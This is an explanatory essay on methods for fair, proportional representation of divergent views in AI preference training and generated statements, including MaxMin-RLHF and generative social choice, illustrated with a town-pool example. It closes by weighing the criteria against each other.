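### Learning the proportions from comparisons

Preference training makes proportional answers harder to achieve, because raters usually compare two answers at a time and nobody records which view each rater holds. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate what share of raters holds each view, using only these comparisons.

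Suppose the residents rank the three views like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | B | A |

View A beats both others by 60 to 40, and view B beats view C by 85 to 15. Kim and colleagues show that standard preference training, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, picks the option with the best average result across its comparisons. Here that is B, which averages 62.5 per cent against 60 for A and 27.5 for C. The trained model would give view B every time, although it is the first choice of only a quarter of the town. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, would give view A every time because A wins both its comparisons, so view C would never appear under either method.

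The alternative starts from the lowest share each view gets in any comparison. Everyone whose first choice is C picks C in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot be larger than C's lowest share. The lowest shares are 60 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 15 per cent for C. They add up to 115 per cent, so the method divides each by 1.15 and has the model give A 52 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 13 per cent.

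Every view is then guaranteed at least 1/1.15, or 87 per cent, of its true share. View B gets more than its share because supporters of C also prefer B to A, and the data don't show how much of B's support consists of first choices. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, and Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based only on comparisons can guarantee every view more than 2/M of its share in all cases, or a fifth when there are ten options.

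The method also limits what people can gain by lying. If the supporters of C pretend to prefer A to B, B's worst result falls to 25 per cent and the model gives C 15 per cent of the time instead of 13. They cannot raise that share further by changing how they rank A and B.

Kim and colleagues prove that a proportional method, which guarantees smaller groups a share, cannot always choose a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. They include a setting that gradually shifts answers from proportional to majority rule.

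One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training and Nash learning both left out at least one film that was somebody's favourite. The proportional method gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share, but its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for standard training. The results were weaker with a small language model. In a test with ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters, the worst-treated colour got 9 per cent of its fair share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. In two further tests with simulated raters, the worst-treated group went from 38 to 50 per cent of its fair share when raters differed over style, but only from 13 to 14 per cent when they differed over expertise. None of the tests involved a contested question, so the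 method's value for views like C is still mostly theoretical.

### The worst-off group

A developer might care less about exact shares than about whether anyone does very badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this idea into a training method. It takes its principle from egalitarian theories of social choice, which judge an outcome by how it treats the person or group that gets least from it. Training works as follows:

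1. The developer collects comparisons from many raters, keeps track of who made each one, and decides how many groups to look for.
2. Software creates one reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The language model writes some answers, and each group's reward model scores them.
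4. Training adjusts the language model to please the group with the lowest average score.
5. The software repeats the scoring and adjustment, and a different group may be the lowest each time.

In symbols, the method looks for the model that maximises

the minimum over all groups u of [average reward for group u] − penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the pool chatbot could make only one statement, and people were satisfied only by their own view, it would do best for the worst-off group by stating each view a third of the time. View C would rise from 15 to 33 per cent and view A would fall from 60 to 33. With four statements, the chatbot could include every view and satisfy everyone. But supporters of A might care how much of the answer reflects their view, and then the method would again favour equal thirds.

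The measured loss to majorities has been much smaller than this. Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model became less accurate in predicting the smaller group's choices as the simulated raters went from two equal groups to a ratio of ten to one. Its accuracy fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a language model with MaxMin-RLHF for three pairs of groups. The table shows how often each group, as simulated by GPT-4, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

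| Pair of groups | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

Each cell lists the group with the larger share in the ten-to-one mix first. That group never lost more than about one percentage point, even compared with whichever of the four mixes gave it the best single-reward model.

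These figures overstate the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF. It appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so it should be compared with the single reward model for equal groups. The gains for the second group are then 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 questions, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence. One answer can also often satisfy both groups in these tests. In a separate experiment, the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones, and the trained model wrote short, positive reviews. By contrast, supporters of A and C cannot both get what they want about the pool, though one answer can still explain both views.

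*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that the method does badly when the worst-off group is also small. When the film-review experiment was repeated with different group sizes, the minority needed a share of about 20 per cent to come close to parity with the majority, so View C, with 15 per cent, would fall short.

The cause is a lack of data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's raters, and the proven upper bound on its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If everyone rates equally often, the bound is about twice as large for C's 15 supporters as for A's 60. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use ratings from all the groups to learn some features of a good answer, and each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight it gives each feature. This improved win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help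 most where a minority shares many preferences with everyone else, such as a liking for clear writing, and may help least with the part of view C that nobody else holds.

Comparing groups in this way has a deeper problem, because comparisons between answers show how much more a group likes one answer than another, but not how satisfied the group is overall. If the software sets one group's scores too low for every answer, that group will look worst off whatever the model writes, and training will keep favoring it to the detriment of the others.

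### Representation for groups that are large enough

Voting theorists instead guarantee some representation to any group that is large enough and agrees on something. Haris Aziz and colleagues set out the basic form of this guarantee in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). Suppose n voters elect a committee of k by each approving some of the candidates. If at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one of those voters approves. The idea is that there is one seat for every n/k voters, so a united group of that size should not go unrepresented.

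In the pool example, the voters are the residents and the candidates are statements. With four statements, the threshold is 100/4 = 25 people. View A exceeds it and view B just reaches it, but view C, with 15 people, falls short, so the chatbot may leave it out. With six statements the threshold is 16.7 people, still too high for view C. With seven it is 14.3, so the answer must include view C. In general, a view is guaranteed inclusion only if the answer has at least 1/(its share) statements, so a view held by 1% of residents would need an answer with 100 statements.

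The basic rule does little for large groups. It would allow one statement for A, one for B and two for C, although A has four times as many supporters as C. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) gives a stronger version, in which a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who agree on at least ℓ candidates deserves ℓ of the seats. View A has 60 supporters, more than twice the 25 needed for one statement, so it would get at least two of the four statements, and B would get at least one. The last could go to A or C. With seven statements, A would get at least four, and B and C at least one each.

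A statement can also satisfy the rule even if it includes nobody's reasons. For example, all 40 supporters of B and C might approve "The pool should set aside some hours for women", even though it omits the religious reasons for view C.

### Statements that nobody has written yet

Committee elections start with a list of candidates. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible statement as a candidate and uses a language model to search for good ones.

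The criterion, called balanced justified representation, assigns each of the n people to one of the k statements, with about n/k people per statement. The set of statements fails if at least n/k people would all rate the same alternative statement θ or higher but each rate their own assigned statement below θ. People rate how fully a statement captures their viewpoint, so a vague sentence about women's hours should score worse with supporters of C than one that explains their faith.

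To build the set, the procedure repeats three steps until it has k statements:

1. Find the statement that can best satisfy n/k of the remaining people, judged by the lowest rating among them.
2. Assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Remove those people.

With four statements, two go to 50 supporters of A and one goes to the 25 supporters of B. The last has to suit the remaining ten supporters of A and 15 supporters of C as well as possible, so it might be as empty as "The pool should serve the whole town." With seven statements, four go to supporters of A, one to supporters of B and one to supporters of C, and the last covers the people left over, mostly supporters of B.

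Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets their criterion if it can perfectly predict how anyone would rate any statement and can always find the best possible statement. The proof starts with a large enough group whose members would all rate some missing statement at least θ. When the procedure chose the statement that led to the first member's removal, the whole group was still present, so the search could have found their missing statement. The n/k people removed in that round must therefore all have rated the chosen statement at least θ. One of them belonged to the group, so the procedure did not ignore the whole group.

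No language model meets these assumptions. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, though it put 87 per cent of pairs with different ratings in the right order. Models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions have enough structure, the procedure can work from random samples of people, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the population. But their bound on the sample size grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements, so using seven statements instead of four to protect view C would multiply it by more than nine.

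### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and generated five statements from the replies. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed unease about abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Eighty-four people thought their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is among the best evidence that a short text can represent a divided public, because the raters were real people whose opinions had not been used to produce the statements.

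The voting procedure may explain only a little of this result, though. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the replies and asked for five statements, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings and three rated theirs below "well".

To find groups that each set had overlooked, the researchers also checked whether people preferred a statement from the other set. The largest group overlooked by their own set had five people, all of whom wanted abortion to be a crime in every case. The largest overlooked by GPT-4o's direct attempt had nine. Both are far below the threshold of 20, so neither group violates the criterion. The five people hold a clear view that another statement captured "exceptionally", but the criterion doesn't entitle a group that small to a statement in a set of five. The check covered only the statements in the other set, so a different statement might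 have revealed a larger group.

### A budget of words

Fixing the number of statements has serious drawbacks. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), instead limits the total number of words and lets the procedure decide how to divide them among statements. Each person in effect controls an equal number of words, and a group has enough for a statement if its members' words add up to the statement's length.

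The pool chatbot's four 25-word statements total 100 words, or one per resident. The supporters of C therefore control 15 words, exactly enough for "Some women can swim only if no men are present, because their faith requires modesty." View C now has a guaranteed place, which it lacked before, in an answer of the same length. If the view took 20 words to state, however, its supporters would not have enough words and the guarantee would fail.

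Boehmer and colleagues also keep the balance requirement. They give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Giving each opinion equal space would satisfy plain justified representation but mislead readers about how common each opinion is. The balanced version requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the larger group's opinion.

They also allow for errors by the language model. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best one, a group has to be twice as large to be sure of a place. For view C, that would mean 30 supporters instead of 15.

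Their tests used reviews of birth-control and obesity drugs, and suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, average ratings were 3.4 to 3.9 for the new procedure and 2.5 to 3.3 for the alternatives. One alternative, which used five statements of any length, scored lower on all four datasets partly because five statements could not cover everyone, even though its texts were two to three times as long. However, GPT-4o supplied the ratings, and the people who wrote the reviews and suggestions never saw the results. The procedure also failed to meet its own criterion for 5 to 19 per cent of the rival statements the researchers checked.

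### Choosing between the criteria

| Criterion | Who defines the groups? | Must a four-statement answer include view C? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 | The auditor | Yes if the auditor compares Muslims with others, unless the chatbot refuses to answer |
| Matching the population | Whoever lists the views | No, and about half of answers omit it if the chatbot draws statements at random |
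| Worst-off group | Software, after the developer sets the number of groups | Only if the software separates C from B and its supporters' reward depends on seeing their view |
| Justified representation, four statements | Nobody | No |
| Balanced representation, 100 words | Nobody | Yes, if 15 words are enough |

Justified representation has the advantage that nobody has to name the groups. It covers any large enough set of people who agree, including dissenters within a religion whom an auditor would have counted with the religion's other members. Under the worst-off rule, a developer who looks for two groups may find only people for and against women's hours. The religious reason would then be merged into view B before training begins.

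Small samples weaken every criterion, but with a sharp threshold, a view can lose its guarantee over a single supporter. View B, for example, would lose its guaranteed place in the four-statement answer if one of its 25 supporters changed sides. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the people sampled. If exactly 15 per cent of a large town holds view C, nearly half of all random samples of 100 will contain fewer than 15 supporters, and view C will lose its guarantee even in a seven-statement answer.

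Organised groups can also exploit a threshold, because they know how much support they need. Fourteen fake residents claiming to support C would raise its support to 29 people out of 114, just over a quarter, and guarantee it one of the four statements. Under the worst-off rule, even fewer might be enough, because the model focuses entirely on a group that seems dissatisfied with everything, even if that group is small. Participants could also hide instructions to the language model in their comments, a risk that both papers on generative social choice raise. Fish and colleagues suggest checking the finished statements by having participants vote on them and on one another's own statements. The organisers would adopt the generated set only if no participant's statement revealed an overlooked group.

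For a council with a question like this one, a word budget seems the best of these options. It protects views that fairly few people hold without presenting them as common, and it doesn't depend on an auditor's list of identities. A word budget is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because there is rarely a survey of its users and an extra hundred words for every such view would soon make its answers unreadable.

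None of the formulas measures whether a view deserves a place. If 25 of the residents wanted to ban Muslims from the pool, justified representation would guarantee them one of the four statements. The council would have to apply a test such as equal standing before counting. A share or a rating also does not measure whether the women who hold view C take part in the town's argument as equals.
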